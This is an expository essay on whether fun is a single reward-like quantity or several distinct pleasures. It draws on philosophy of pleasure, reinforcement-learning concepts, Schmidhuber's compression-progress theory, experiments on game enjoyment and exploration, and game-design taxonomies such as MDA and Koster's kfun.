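# Whether fun is a single reward signal or many different pleasures

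## What it means to call fun one thing or many

Fun is the enjoyment of an activity that a person does for its own sake, as in play. English speakers apply the word to very different activities. In one evening, a woman might solve a logic puzzle on the train, joke with friends over dinner, and ride a roller coaster with them at the fair. The next morning, she might tell a colleague that all three were fun.

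It is hard to say what the three activities have in common. The puzzle took silence and concentration, and she was stuck for most of the journey. The joking needed other people and hardly any concentration. On the coaster she did nothing except hold on, and part of what she felt was fear. One view is that each activity gave her some amount of a single quantity, much like the number engineers use to train a reinforcement-learning system, a program that learns by trial and error. The opposing view is that "fun" is one word for many processes that share little. Philosophers have long had a similar dispute. Aristotle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) reports, argued that pleasure varies in kind with the activity it depends on, while many later philosophers took it to be one simple feeling. The modern dispute persists partly because "the same" can mean at least four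 things, and people often use evidence about one of them to settle another.

### Fun and its neighbors

Fun has no settled definition. In *A Liberating-Engagement Theory of Consumer Fun*, the marketing researchers Oh and Pham (2022) say they know of no accepted formal definition, and they date the word's sense of light-hearted pleasure only to the eighteenth century. They propose that fun combines immersion in something pleasant with a sense of release from everyday restrictions, a theory they built from interviews and written accounts and then tested with surveys and experiments. In *The Semantics of Fun*, Blythe and Hassenzahl (2018) complain that researchers who design for enjoyment often use "enjoyment", "pleasure" and "fun" interchangeably, and they doubt that any of these terms reduces to a single definition. Any terminology here is therefore partly stipulated, though ordinary cases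 still show differences between the words.

Pleasure is a broader term than fun, covering any experience that feels good or that a person likes for its own sake, from a sweet taste to satisfaction at a proof. A hot bath is pleasant, but hardly anyone would call it fun. *Is Fun a Matter of Grammar?* (Field, 2022) gives massages and a good breakfast as further examples. It also borrows a scene from the researcher Alan Dix, in which friends quietly sip wine beside a lake while ducks and swans gather. The scene is sociable and delightful, but "fun" still seems the wrong word for it.

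Enjoyment is pleasure in something, usually something a person is doing or attending to. Someone who wakes up in a good mood for no reason she can name has pleasure without enjoying anything in particular. Enjoyment is also broader than fun, since people enjoy their work more often than they call it fun. The word "fun" describes kinds of activity as well as particular occasions. Field points out that a person can play a fun video game without enjoying himself, say because he is losing. On the definition above, he is not having fun, although that kind of game is usually fun to play.

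Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a mental state is, and researchers often treat it as a scale from bad to good. It is broader than pleasure, since a toothache has negative valence but involves no pleasure. Valence can also differ from fun, because it describes a moment and fun often describes a whole episode. A roller coaster rider may feel something close to dread as the car climbs toward the first drop, so her valence at that moment would be negative, even though she has fun on the ride as a whole. Judging how much fun the ride was therefore requires deciding how to weigh the unpleasant moments against the pleasant ones.

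Desire moves a person to get or do something. A man still playing a phone game at two in the morning, irritated with the game and himself, wants the next round but does not enjoy it. Pleasure can also come without a prior desire, as when someone enjoys a fragrance drifting past an open window.

Happiness is the hardest of these words to define. In its momentary sense it is close to joy, and Oh and Pham point out that it is usually about something. A fan is happy that her team won and stays happy after the game, whereas the fun of an activity tends to stop when the activity does. News of a promotion can make someone happy even if reading the email isn't fun. In the longer-term sense, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) describes a deeply distressed person who keeps so busy that most of her moments are pleasant, though she breaks down in tears when things go quiet.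 She has plenty of pleasure, and perhaps fun too, but it would be odd to call her happy. The same entry also describes a suffering artist who wholeheartedly affirms her life despite feeling bad for much of it. If happiness means satisfaction with one's life, she is happy even though she has little pleasure.

Field goes further than separating the words and proposes that "fun" names no feeling at all. He thinks it marks a generic sentence, the kind that states a regularity ("the sun sets in the west") rather than a single event ("the sun is setting in the west"). On this account, board games can be fun because people can play the same game many times, while coffee is merely enjoyable because nobody can drink the same cup twice. Baths seem to be a counterexample, since a person can return to the same tub every Sunday as regularly as to the same chess club, and the bath does not become fun.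 Field also relies mostly on his own judgment of which sentences sound natural, and he grants that readers may disagree about some of them. But he is right that people's use of one word for the puzzle and the coaster is weak evidence that the two put them in the same state.

### Reward, return, value and prediction error

Reward, the other side of the comparison, has an exact definition in reinforcement learning. At each time step, a program, called the learner, is in some situation, or state. It takes an action, enters a new state and receives a number, the reward. The reward function is the rule that turns situations into reward. It can use many inputs, such as position, speed, battery level and whether somebody is shouting, and still produce one number, called a scalar reward. A designer can also make it produce a list of numbers, one for each kind of good, called a vector reward. The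 standard theory uses scalars. The reward hypothesis further claims that any goal amounts to accumulating one such number, but the definitions do not settle whether this is true.

The learner's task is to make the return as large as possible. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) usually lies between 0 and 1. Suppose riding the coaster takes two steps of queueing, each with a reward of −1, followed by a reward of +10 for the ride. With γ = 0.9, the return from joining the queue is −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2, but a learner that looked only at the next reward would not join.

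The value of a state, V(s), is the return the learner can expect on average if it starts from there. A place at the front of the queue has a high value even though standing in it is no reward. Nobody hands the learner these values, so it has to estimate them, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, sets out a common way of doing so called temporal-difference learning. After each step the learner compares its old estimate with a slightly better informed one. The difference is the reward prediction error, δ (delta):

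δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the state the learner left, s′ is the state it reached, and r is the reward it received on the way.

The woman on the train can illustrate the arithmetic if we treat her as a learner of this kind. Her grid is half full, and she values that position at 5. Then she spots a deduction that completes a row, which gives her a reward of 1 and a grid she values at 8. With γ = 0.9, the prediction error is 1 + 7.2 − 5 = 3.2. The step went better than she expected, so she raises her estimate for the half-full grid by a fraction of the error. If the fraction is one tenth, the estimate goes from 5 to 5.32. If she had seen the deduction coming and had valued the half-full grid at 8.2 all along, the same reward of 1 would have given an error of zero.

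At the moment of insight, even this toy learner has three different numbers: a reward of 1, a new value of 8 and an error of 3.2. The claim that fun is "like a reward signal" is unclear until we specify which number fun is like. If it is like the reward, an expected insight is as much fun as a surprising one, but if it is like the error, a fully expected insight is no fun at all, however good it is. The mathematics also leaves out feeling. A chess program may get +1 for a win, and that is a stored number whether or not the program feels anything.

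### Two senses of "intrinsic"

The word "intrinsic" has different meanings in ethics and reinforcement learning. In ethics, a thing has intrinsic value if it is good for its own sake and not just for what it leads to. In reinforcement learning, an intrinsic reward is one that the learner computes internally, for instance for having learned something, rather than one it gets for an outside result.

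Both halves of the engineering definition matter, because "intrinsic" is easy to confuse with "internal". *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) uses hunger to show the difference. Hunger comes from the animal's own body, so the motivation is internal, but it is extrinsic because the outcome that matters is food from the environment. *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning* (2019) calls the usual term misleading for this reason and suggests that "epistemic motivations" might have been better, but keeps the old name out of respect for tradition. The 2022 survey adds that extrinsic rewards, unlike intrinsic ones, do not depend on the learner's past experience. A coin gives the same reward the hundredth time as the first, while a reward for discovery shrinks as there is less left to discover.

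Psychologists had earlier used the word "intrinsic" for activity that people pursue "for its own sake". Their stock example contrasts a student who does his mathematics homework because it interests him with a classmate who does it for the grade. This is close to the definition of fun, but it concerns why someone acts and leaves open whether what he gets out of acting is good.

Something can be intrinsic in the engineering sense but not in the ethical sense, or the other way around. An engineer who gives a warehouse robot a bonus for visiting unfamiliar aisles has given it an intrinsic reward, though she may see nothing good in the exploring itself and want only the map. A hungry man's pleasure in his soup goes with an extrinsic reward, but many philosophers would call that pleasure good in itself. So even if fun turned out to be an intrinsic reward in the engineer's sense, that would not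 show whether it has intrinsic value.

### Four claims of unity

Someone who says that fun is one thing may be making any of these claims:

- One source: the same kind of event causes all fun. A leading candidate is learning progress, an improvement in a person's model of the world.
- One feeling: all fun feels alike in some respect.
- One signal: the same quantity in the brain underlies all fun.
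- One scale: a single number for each option can represent the choices people make between them.

None of the four claims implies any other. To show this, it is enough to describe, for each claim, a person for whom only that claim is true.

Fun could have a single source and still be many things in other ways. A person might have fun only when she is learning something, yet solving a puzzle and riding a roller coaster for the first time could feel completely different to her. Separate processes in her brain could respond to the two experiences, and her choices between them could follow no pattern.

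Thirst, noise and the wrong glasses can all cause much the same headache. A person's fun might likewise always have the same warm quality, even if unrelated events set it off, different brain processes produce it and the person's choices are erratic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* describes a similar reply open to those who think pleasure is a distinctive feeling. They can grant that games, poetry, music and conversation are very different activities but hold that the same pleasure accompanies them all.

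A single signal can combine several sources, as when a heating controller runs the boiler on the average temperature of three rooms. If the rooms are at 15, 19 and 23 degrees, the controller uses 19, and nobody could tell from that number which room was cold. Engineers build artificial learners in the same way, and *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a weighted sum as a common way to combine intrinsic and extrinsic reward. If each has a weight of one half, a step that earns 4 for discovery and 2 for the task gets a total of 3, and so does a step that earns 1 and 5. A brain that worked this way would have one signal from many sources, but the person might feel each contribution and never the total. She might not choose by the total either. For example, she might prefer a roller coaster to a puzzle and the puzzle to a night of jokes, but pick the jokes over the coaster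 because she promised her friends. Those choices form a cycle, so they can't be represented by giving each activity one fixed number.

A person's choices can fit a single scale of fun even if no single feeling explains them. Suppose a man always chooses the roller coaster over the puzzle, the puzzle over the jokes, and the coaster over the jokes. If the three options are numbered 3, 2 and 1, the higher number always predicts his choice. The numbers 100, 2 and 1 would work just as well, because only their order matters. He may have a different reason for each choice, with no feeling common to the three options and nothing in his head that matches the numbers.

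These claims are logically independent, but they can still be evidence for one another. If the brain had a single signal for fun and people chose by it, we would expect their choices to be consistent. But inferring one claim from another takes an extra premise, in this case that people choose by the signal, and that premise needs its own support. For example, a joke feels nothing like a steep drop, which is evidence against a single feeling but not against a single scale.

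### Who needs the answer

The question matters to hedonists because they need to measure pleasure. Ethical hedonism holds that only pleasure has positive value and only pain or displeasure has negative value. To compare two lives, or two evenings, a hedonist has to say which contains more pleasure on balance, which requires amounts that can be added and subtracted. If pleasures feel so different that they share no common feeling, it becomes unclear what those amounts measure. Philosophers discuss this as the heterogeneity problem. Everyday talk gives the hedonist some support. An older revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on pleasure remarks that people often say one thing gives them more pleasure than another even when the experiences are otherwise unlike. A hedonist could also give up on a common feeling and infer the amounts from people's choices. But a ranking of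 three options fits the amounts 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 equally well, so it doesn't provide amounts to add. Choices also follow desire, so they can be a poor guide to pleasure. The man with his phone at two in the morning, for example, keeps choosing a game he does not enjoy.

People who build systems that learn what others value start with choices and ratings, because these are most of what they can observe. *Leveling up fun*, a study by Brändle, Wu and Schulz of what makes video games enjoyable, uses a different stand-in for enjoyment in each of its three large data sets: the share of votes that were positive in a puzzle game, the number of awards in a racing game, and the proportion of players who gave a level a star in a platform game. A system that only has to predict such responses may need only one scale, even if many different feelings lie behind them. But suppose the system also plans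 people's evenings, learns one number for each evening, and finds that it can raise the number by booking roller coasters every night. If puzzles and time with friends provided goods that roller coasters don't, the total could keep rising while people lost those goods.

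## The theory that fun is learning progress

The most detailed theory that all fun has one source began as a design for curious machines. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, Schmidhuber (2010) argues that a learner has fun when its model of the world improves, and that the amount of fun equals the amount of improvement. He applies this to babies, physicists, painters and comedians as well as robots. If he is right, puzzles, jokes and roller coasters are all fun for the same reason, however different they feel.

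### Paying a learner for the bits it saves

Schmidhuber's machine has two main parts. A predictor learns a model of everything the machine has observed and done, and a controller chooses what to do next. The controller is a reinforcement learner whose intrinsic reward is the predictor's latest improvement, so it learns to choose actions that help the predictor improve further.

He measures improvement in bits, because he treats predicting a sequence and compressing it as nearly the same job. Someone who can predict most of a sequence can store the rule she predicts with and a list of the places where it fails, instead of the whole sequence. The number of bits she needs is the combined length of the rule and the list. The rule's length has to count, because otherwise a learner could "explain" anything by memorizing it.

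The intrinsic reward is the number of bits that the latest learning has saved. The formula appears most cleanly in a short critique of the theory by Looks, in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*. With simpler labels it is:

intrinsic reward = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

Here h is the learner's whole history, including the newest experience. The compressor before learning from that experience is p_old, and the compressor afterwards is p_new. C is the number of bits each compressor needs to store h. Both compressors must encode the same history. Otherwise every new experience would look like a setback, because a longer history takes more bits to store.

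Suppose a panel of 1,000 light bulbs flashes up a picture. A learner that sees no pattern needs one bit per bulb, on or off, so describing the picture takes 1,000 bits. Then it finds a rule that predicts most of the bulbs correctly. The rule takes 60 bits to write down and the exceptions take 340, so the description now takes 400 bits, and the learner's reward is the 600 bits saved. When the same picture flashes up again, the learner's compression doesn't improve and the reward is 0. If the bulbs had come on at random, no amount of study would have shortened the description, and the reward would have been 0 from the start.

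A learner that found the rule in two steps, going from 1,000 bits to 700 and then to 400, would get a reward of 300 at each step. The total reward from the picture can't exceed the length of the learner's first description minus the length of the shortest possible one, however many steps the learner takes. So on this theory, anything that stays the same, like a film or a finished puzzle, holds a limited amount of fun for a given person, and she can use it up.

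Schmidhuber's learner also gets bored in a dark room, where it can soon predict everything, and in front of a screen of white noise, where it can never predict anything, because its model doesn't improve in either case. His earlier paper *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) uses the same idea to separate beauty from interest. A face close to the average of the faces a person has seen takes few bits to store, so he calls it beautiful. It is interesting only while the person is still finding the regularities that let them store it in fewer bits.

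The controller can look in unfamiliar places for things the predictor can learn. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, every red box holds a new pattern that is easy to learn and every blue box holds noise. The controller can learn to open red boxes even though the predictor can't tell in advance which pattern the next one holds.

A person has to pick up a puzzle before she has learned anything from it. To account for this, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, define interestingness as the progress a learner can expect. They prove that, for an idealized learner, the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one. They confirmed the trend in three very simple kinds of computing system but did not test people. Still, the result matches the familiar experience that someone who has been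 stuck on a puzzle for a while has some reason to put it away.

### Melodies, jokes and hot baths

Schmidhuber's own evidence about human fun is mostly examples. In one, a listener wants a song familiar enough for her to pick up a new regularity quickly, not one she has just heard twenty times or one whose rhythm and harmony are completely foreign to her. He makes a similar argument about paintings and physics. Newton's law of gravity, for example, is a short rule that compresses a huge number of observations of falling things. He also describes learning to juggle in front of a mirror and noticing a silly grin on his face whenever he made progress.

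His example of a joke is the statement that four big F's drive all organisms: feeding, fighting, fleeing and mating. A reader who expects a fourth F needs extra bits to encode "mating". Almost at once she connects it with the word she expected and with what she already knows about the other three, and the whole line then takes fewer bits to store. On his account, the fun of the joke is this reduction in bits.

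This explanation is clever, but nobody has measured how many bits a reader saves by getting the joke. A reader who needs a friend to explain the joke is also an awkward case. He ends up with the same connection, so he should save about the same number of bits, but he probably doesn't laugh. Schmidhuber has a partial answer, because he stresses that progress has to be quick, and an explanation spreads the saving over a longer time.

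Looks reports a harder counterexample from Steve Rayhawk. A pseudorandom generator is a program that turns a short number, the seed, into a long string that looks random. In his example, a person is given a two-million-bit string from such a generator, and then its one-million-bit seed. She can now replace the string with the seed and a short program, saving about a million bits. By the formula, she should find this funnier than any joke she has ever heard.

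The counterexample depends on how the learner counts effort. If computing time didn't count, she could have tried every possible seed herself, and hearing the right one would save her nothing. But Schmidhuber built the theory for learners with limited time, such as people. Looks suggests weighting the bits by what they are about, so that progress on faces, stories or other people's relationships counts for a lot and progress on pseudorandom strings counts for nothing. He admits this is less elegant. It also weakens the claim that fun has a single source, because the explanation would then rely heavily on a list of the things people care about.

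Schmidhuber uses learning progress to explain only some pleasures. He splits the learner's total reward into external and intrinsic reward, which a designer can add together, and his compression formula covers only the intrinsic part. "External" means outside the brain, so it includes signals from the rest of the body. A hot bath on a cold day, for example, feels good because it satisfies a built-in target for body temperature. *Driven by Compression Progress* excludes the bath from its explanation for this reason, along with a song that someone loves because it reminds her of her first kiss.

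This limit is sensible for a theory of curiosity, but it makes the roller coaster hard to classify. On a first ride, the woman's body may well learn to predict the drops and turns. But if part of the thrill is a built-in response to falling, that part is external reward, which the theory doesn't cover. Schmidhuber could define "fun" as only the learning part, but then the theory would be true by definition. People ordinarily call the thrill of falling fun, whatever its origin.

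### What 1.8 million votes show

Brändle and colleagues tested the theory on people who were playing for no other purpose than to play. Their prediction was an inverted U. Very easy levels of a game have little left to teach, and players get no grip on very hard ones, so enjoyment should peak somewhere in between. They looked for this pattern in three games whose players build levels for one another:

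| Game | Levels | Votes | Measure of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robozzle (puzzles) | 7,994 | 376,341 | Players' ratings, from 1 to 5 |
| Trackmania (racing) | 138,662 | 614,770 | One of four categories, chosen by the level's creator |
| Super Mario Maker (jumping and running) | 115,032 | 795,313 | Share of players who tried the level and didn't finish it |

The inverted U appeared in all three, but it fitted less well in Super Mario Maker. Players liked levels of medium difficulty and also very easy ones, and among the easier levels they preferred the simpler ones. A curve with an extra bend described the data better than a plain inverted U.

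Brändle and colleagues had two explanations for the bend. One was that players may prefer levels whose difficulty matches what they expect. The creator of each Super Mario Maker level labels it with a difficulty category, and the label is often wrong. Players gave the most stars to levels about as hard as the label suggested, and fewer to levels that were harder or easier. The other explanation was that people may like finishing a level. The game data couldn't separate a liking for success from a liking for low difficulty, so the researchers ran two experiments.

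In the first, 98 people spent ten minutes guessing the next number from a series of machines. Each machine's numbers clustered around an average, with a variance of 0.1, 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. At a variance of 1, the numbers typically fall within about one point of the average, and at 1,000, within about 32 points. After three guesses, players could leave for a new machine at any time. Everyone got three dollars regardless of how well or how much they played, and the researchers took the number of guesses at a machine as a sign of enjoyment.

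They also simulated a learner that revised its estimate of the machine's average after every number and left when the revisions became small. It learned almost everything about the least variable machines at once and almost nothing from the most variable ones. Given its starting assumptions, it kept making progress longest at variances of 10 and 100, whereas people stayed longest at a variance of 1. People also stayed longer when a machine's numbers varied about as much as those from earlier machines.

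In the second experiment, 44 people uncovered hidden numbers on grids, one tile at a time. On some grids neighboring tiles had similar values, so players could learn a lot about a tile from the one beside it, and on others neighboring values were largely unrelated. The researchers separately varied the size of the numbers, which were points but didn't add up to a score and couldn't be exchanged for anything. Smoothness, the similarity between neighboring values, ranged from 0.25 to 16. The simulated learner kept progressing longest at 2 or 4, and people stayed longest at 8. People also opened more tiles when the points were higher.

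Both experiments found an inverted U, but in each the peak was at an easier level than the one where the simulated learner kept learning longest. The researchers can explain this for the guessing game, because their simulation peaks at a lower variance if the learner starts out expecting steadier machines, but they didn't measure what people expected at the start. In the grid game, the evidence for a fall on the smooth side of the peak comes from a single setting. A simpler reading of both results is that people enjoy getting things right as well as learning, and will accept learning a little less to get more right.

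The effect of the points is more of a problem for the idea that fun has a single source. Adding 30 to every number in a grid doesn't make the grid more informative, but people still wanted to see more of it. Brändle and colleagues conclude that learning progress matters, but so do expectations and success. They point out that their two kinds of measure don't capture quite the same thing. A star shows how someone judged a level afterwards, while staying at a machine shows only that someone wants to go on.

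### Other routes to an inverted U

Even a perfect inverted U would be weak evidence for learning progress, because other theories predict the same shape. *Mastering uncertainty* (Deterding, Andersen and colleagues, 2022) describes an old formula by the psychologist Atkinson that doesn't involve learning. Atkinson thought that people want to succeed at hard tasks because they would be proud of doing so. In his formula, the pull of a task is the chance of success multiplied by the pride it would bring, and the pride equals one minus the chance. The pull is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 at a 90 percent chance of success, 0.09 again at 10 percent, and highest at 50 percent, where it is 0.25.

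The relationship between curiosity and confidence can also depend on a person's surroundings. *A rational analysis of curiosity* (2017) models people as curious about whatever is most useful to learn. If they are likely to need the things they have encountered often, their curiosity follows an inverted U, peaking at a moderate level of confidence. If how often they have encountered something is unrelated to whether they will need it, they prefer novelty and are most curious about what they know least.

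The measures also have problems. Robozzle players rate difficulty themselves, which can make the result circular, because a player who loved a level is unlikely to call it too hard or too easy and so rates it in the middle. Brändle and colleagues mention this risk and rely on their other two games to avoid it. But the Trackmania data count the total number of awards per track, so tracks of medium difficulty could receive more awards just because more people drive them. The Super Mario Maker measure has neither problem, and its results depart most from the predicted curve.

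Cutting, Deterding and colleagues (2023), in *Difficulty-skill balance does not affect engagement and enjoyment*, set difficulty directly instead of asking about it. They had 311 people play a short board game against a computer opponent programmed to aim for a 15-point loss against one group, a draw against another, and a 15-point win against the third. Everyone in the easy group won their last game, and 94 percent of the hard group lost theirs.

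Enjoyment differed little between the games, averaging 39.3 on a seven-question scale for the easy game, 38.2 for the balanced one and 37.5 for the hard one. These differences were not statistically significant. After the paid part was over, 20, 29 and 30 percent of people, respectively, chose to play again, and those differences were not significant either.

Brändle and colleagues count this study as evidence for learning progress. The opponent adjusted to each player, so a player who improved kept winning or losing by roughly the same margin and saw no sign of her improvement. The preference for middling difficulty was absent, as Brändle and colleagues would expect if progress had caused it. But the study had no comparison group of players who could see themselves improve. And if progress makes games fun, it is odd that people enjoyed this one so much when they couldn't see their own.

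Cutting and colleagues also found no correlation between enjoyment and improvement from the first full game to the last. This is at most weak evidence against the theory. Players would have ended near the target score whether they learned a great deal about the game or nothing, so the change in score is a poor measure of learning. The researchers suggest using the same opponent to give different players different rates of improvement, which would be a much better test.

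### Rival quantities

Learning progress is one of several quantities that could reward a curious machine, and each of the others could be the basis of a different theory that fun has a single source.

Novelty is the reward for encountering something rare. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) defines it as the negative logarithm of the share of past visits that went to the same place. A place that accounts for 1 in 100 visits gives a reward of about 6.6 bits, and one that accounts for half of all visits gives 1 bit.

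In 1990, Schmidhuber built his first curious machines, which were rewarded for surprise, meaning errors in prediction. The next year he switched to rewarding a machine for improvement in its predictions. A machine rewarded for surprise will keep watching television static, because it never learns to predict the next speckle. Engineers call this the noisy TV problem.

Information gain rewards changes in belief. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads. If the first toss lands tails, the coin must be fair, and the toss gives 1 bit of information about the coin. Later tosses are still unpredictable, but they give no more information about it. Information gain is close to learning progress, though Herrmann and Schmidhuber note that the two can differ, partly because information gain usually leaves out the length of the model.

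An empowerment reward depends on how much a learner's choice of action can affect what it observes next. A learner choosing between two buttons that reliably produce different pictures has 1 bit of empowerment, or 0 if both buttons are broken. The working buttons remain rewarding even after the learner knows exactly what they do. A child who flicks a light on and off forty times seems to be seeking empowerment more than learning progress.

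These rewards can favor opposite choices. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, imagine a machine with a display and an alarm that will ring once or never. At the start, the learner can find out whether the alarm will ring, but the display then goes dead for good. Or it can keep the display, which responds to its buttons with digits and random colors, by rules the learner already knows. They prove that versions of the novelty, surprise and empowerment rewards all favor playing with the display, although it teaches the learner nothing. That is a defect for an engineer who wants exploration, but it might be a merit in a theory of fun, since plenty of people would rather press the buttons.

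These rival explanations may also be related. *An Information-Geometric Approach to Artificial Curiosity* (2025) treats novelty and surprise as two cases of one formula, with an adjustable parameter set to 0 for novelty and −1 for surprise. This would simplify the mathematics, but it would show that fun has one source only if people turned out to use the same parameter value for different activities.

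Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested three of these quantities against one another in people in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*. Participants clicked through a network of 61 pictures in search of three that paid 2, 3 or 4 Swiss francs. Fifty of the pictures formed a region where no picture paid and most clicks led to another picture at random. Each participant had to reach a paying picture five times, and the researchers arranged the network so that in practice each person kept finding the same one. They analyzed the choices of 57 people.

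People stayed interested in the random region, whereas a seeker of information gain would have lost interest once it had worked out that the region was random. Those whose picture paid only 2 francs had a reason to look for something better, and they searched for just as long in the last rounds as in the earlier ones, much of the time in the random region. Some people went back there even after finding the 4-franc picture. Being lost doesn't fully explain this, since 30 of the 57 could afterwards reconstruct the whole path to the money. A model that rewarded novelty fitted their choices better than models that rewarded information gain or surprise.

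This result counts somewhat against the learning-progress theory. But the participants were searching for money, and they weren't asked whether they enjoyed it. The experiment also tested information gain, which is related to compression progress but not the same. Other tasks favor other rivals. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025), which didn't measure enjoyment either, studied adults and children in an open-ended game. The players who explored most successfully scored high on empowerment and on the variety of situations they reached. Information gain tracked success less well, possibly because a player can collect a lot of it by trying actions that do nothing.

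### Doing better than expected

Deterding and colleagues propose a rival account that comes closer to a theory of enjoyment. They start from predictive processing, the view that the brain constantly predicts what it is about to sense and works to reduce its errors. They define uncertainty as the error a person expects to make, and propose that people feel good when they reduce it faster than they expected to and bad when they reduce it more slowly. They find this largely compatible with the game designer Raph Koster's claim that fun is learning.

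The predictive-processing account from Deterding and colleagues resembles Schmidhuber's theory, but the two differ in much the same way as reward prediction error and reward. Suppose a player expects to resolve 5 bits of uncertainty a minute in a new game and actually resolves 8. Under Schmidhuber's formula, her reward is 8 a minute. For Deterding and colleagues, her pleasure depends on the 3 she didn't expect. If she keeps learning at the same pace, she will come to expect 8. Her reward under Schmidhuber's formula will still be 8, but on the predictive-processing account the pleasure will be gone.

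The results of Brändle and colleagues count against this version. If people enjoy doing better than expected, they should prefer levels that turn out easier than their labels indicated, but in Super Mario Maker they preferred levels that matched their labels. Defenders could answer that the label is not the expectation that matters, because a player may see within seconds that a level is easier than its label and revise what she expects of herself. Nobody recorded how quickly she then improved compared with her new expectation. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test.

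Deterding and colleagues have a good example in Soulslike games, which are so difficult that even skilled players die repeatedly, yet people play them for dozens or hundreds of hours. A theory based on progress can explain this, because a player can lose to the same monster thirty times and still learn a little more about its attacks each time. If the fun of a game were the feeling of doing well, we would expect these players to switch to something easier.

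### Fun with nothing left to learn

Idle games are a possible counterexample to the theory. The player clicks to produce cookies, for example, and spends them on devices that produce more cookies, until the game plays itself. Success is certain even if she does nothing. A rising counter is also very easy to compress, so Schmidhuber's theory predicts that she will be bored within minutes. Deterding and colleagues reply that the growth keeps speeding up, so players who aren't working out a clever strategy can still enjoy faster progress than they expected. But this can explain weeks of play only if players keep underestimating growth they have watched many times. Many players may also want the next upgrade without much enjoying it, in which case idle games wouldn't be a counterexample to any theory of fun.

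A player who starts a game she loves for the seventh time is surely often still making progress, because a game can be played differently each time. She may be trying a weapon she has never used, or shaving a minute off her time. But Brändle and colleagues accept that people enjoy solving a Rubik's Cube when they already know how, and they say that they aren't trying to explain every case.

Forgetting doesn't help the theory, even though a player who has forgotten half the game can learn it again. If the formula adds 200 bits of reward when she relearns something, it must also have subtracted 200 bits when she forgot it. That would make forgetting the opposite of fun, which it isn't. Schmidhuber's ideal learner never forgets in any case, because he specifies that it stores everything.

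The remaining defense is to treat the pleasure of an old favorite as external reward, like the song from the first kiss. But if a defender does this whenever people enjoy something they have stopped learning from, no case of fun could count against the theory. She needs a measure of progress that doesn't depend on whether people are having fun, and *Driven by Compression Progress* proposes one. People would try to predict sequences of events with a hidden pattern and rate how rewarding it felt as their predictions improved. The ratings should be highest when the predictions are improving fastest and fall to zero once the predictions are perfect.

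Slapstick would be a good way to test the theory. When a man in a film walks toward a rake on the lawn, the audience knows what is coming, so there is little to learn even on a first viewing. On a second viewing there is almost nothing to learn, yet people may laugh again. They could still be learning something else, such as how a friend who hasn't seen the film reacts. Their laughter also fades with repetition, as the theory predicts, but a theory that fun comes from novelty predicts that too. Stronger evidence against the learning theory would be a person who watches alone, can predict the scene frame by frame, and still finds it funny.

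The theory also has trouble explaining why people can learn fast without having any fun. Brändle and colleagues give the example of studying for a boring exam. Since Schmidhuber adds external to intrinsic reward, he can say that the student's tiredness and worry outweigh what she gains from learning. But the formula identifies fun with the intrinsic part alone, so she should still be having a good deal of fun, which most students would deny. Looks's weights would solve the problem if the exam material had a low weight and the puzzle on the train a high one. The weights would then account for the difference in fun, but someone would still have to explain why people care more about the puzzle than the exam material.

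## Kinds of fun and what a list of kinds can show

Slapstick and boring exams would not be a problem for a theory of fun if "fun" were only a label for several different things. Game designers have a practical reason to think it is such a label, since a tester who reports that a level isn't fun has told them very little about what to change. *MDA*, a guide to game design that Hunicke, LeBlanc and Zubek based on workshops they taught from 2001 to 2004, proposes replacing the word with a vocabulary for the emotional responses that a game produces.

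### Eight kinds in one evening

Their list has eight entries. The last column below applies them to the puzzle on the train, the jokes over dinner and the roller coaster.

| Kind | A game as... | In the woman's evening |
|---|---|---|
| Sensation | sense-pleasure | The first drop on the coaster |
| Fantasy | make-believe | Nothing, unless the coaster poses as a runaway mine train |
| Narrative | drama | A friend's long story about a bad date |
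| Challenge | obstacle course | The puzzle |
| Fellowship | social framework | The joking, and screaming together on the coaster |
| Discovery | uncharted territory | A new kind of deduction in the puzzle; a first ride |
| Expression | self-discovery | Making up jokes of her own |
| Submission | pastime | The puzzle again, as a way to get through a train journey |

On this description, the puzzle and the joking have nothing in common, and the coaster overlaps a little with each. The list also helps explain, as the single word "fun" can't, why a game appeals to one player and not another, or to the same player on Friday but not on Monday. Hunicke and colleagues describe charades as mostly fellowship with some challenge, and they list challenge as a main element of the shooting game Quake. They say there is no formula for the proportions that make a game fun.

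The number eight has no special significance, though. Hunicke and colleagues call the list incomplete and credit Quake with "competition", which isn't on it. Creating Games' *12 Kinds of Fun* mentions rival lists of four and fourteen kinds. It also asks whether fantasy and narrative are separate, and whether submission is a kind of fun or just what happens when a game is good enough to become a hobby. LeBlanc's website describes expression as a soap box, which is quite different from the self-discovery described in his paper with Hunicke. These are categories for talking about games, and designers can divide them as finely as they find useful.

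### Koster and "kfun"

In his 2004 book *A Theory of Fun for Game Design*, Koster recognized only one kind of fun, mastering a problem mentally. A reviewer on the blog *Only a Game* objected that this forced him to exclude every use of "fun" that didn't fit, and that he should have coined a new word instead. Koster (2005) quotes and answers the objection in *Sorts of fun, sorts of kfun?*, using the reviewer's term "kfun" for his narrow sense of the word.

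Koster replies that kfun is the brain's positive feedback for learning, and that three other things often accompany it. Delight is the pleasure of recognizing a pattern, and at its strongest it sends chills down the spine. Visceral reactions, such as vertigo, come largely from the inner ear. Social maneuvering produces its own emotions, including pride in one's children and pleasure at a rival's failure. Any of these can occur without kfun. For example, a parent whose child drags him around an amusement park may feel several of the social emotions without any kfun. But Koster thinks kfun is present almost everywhere, and he admits that this is why he called it simply "fun".

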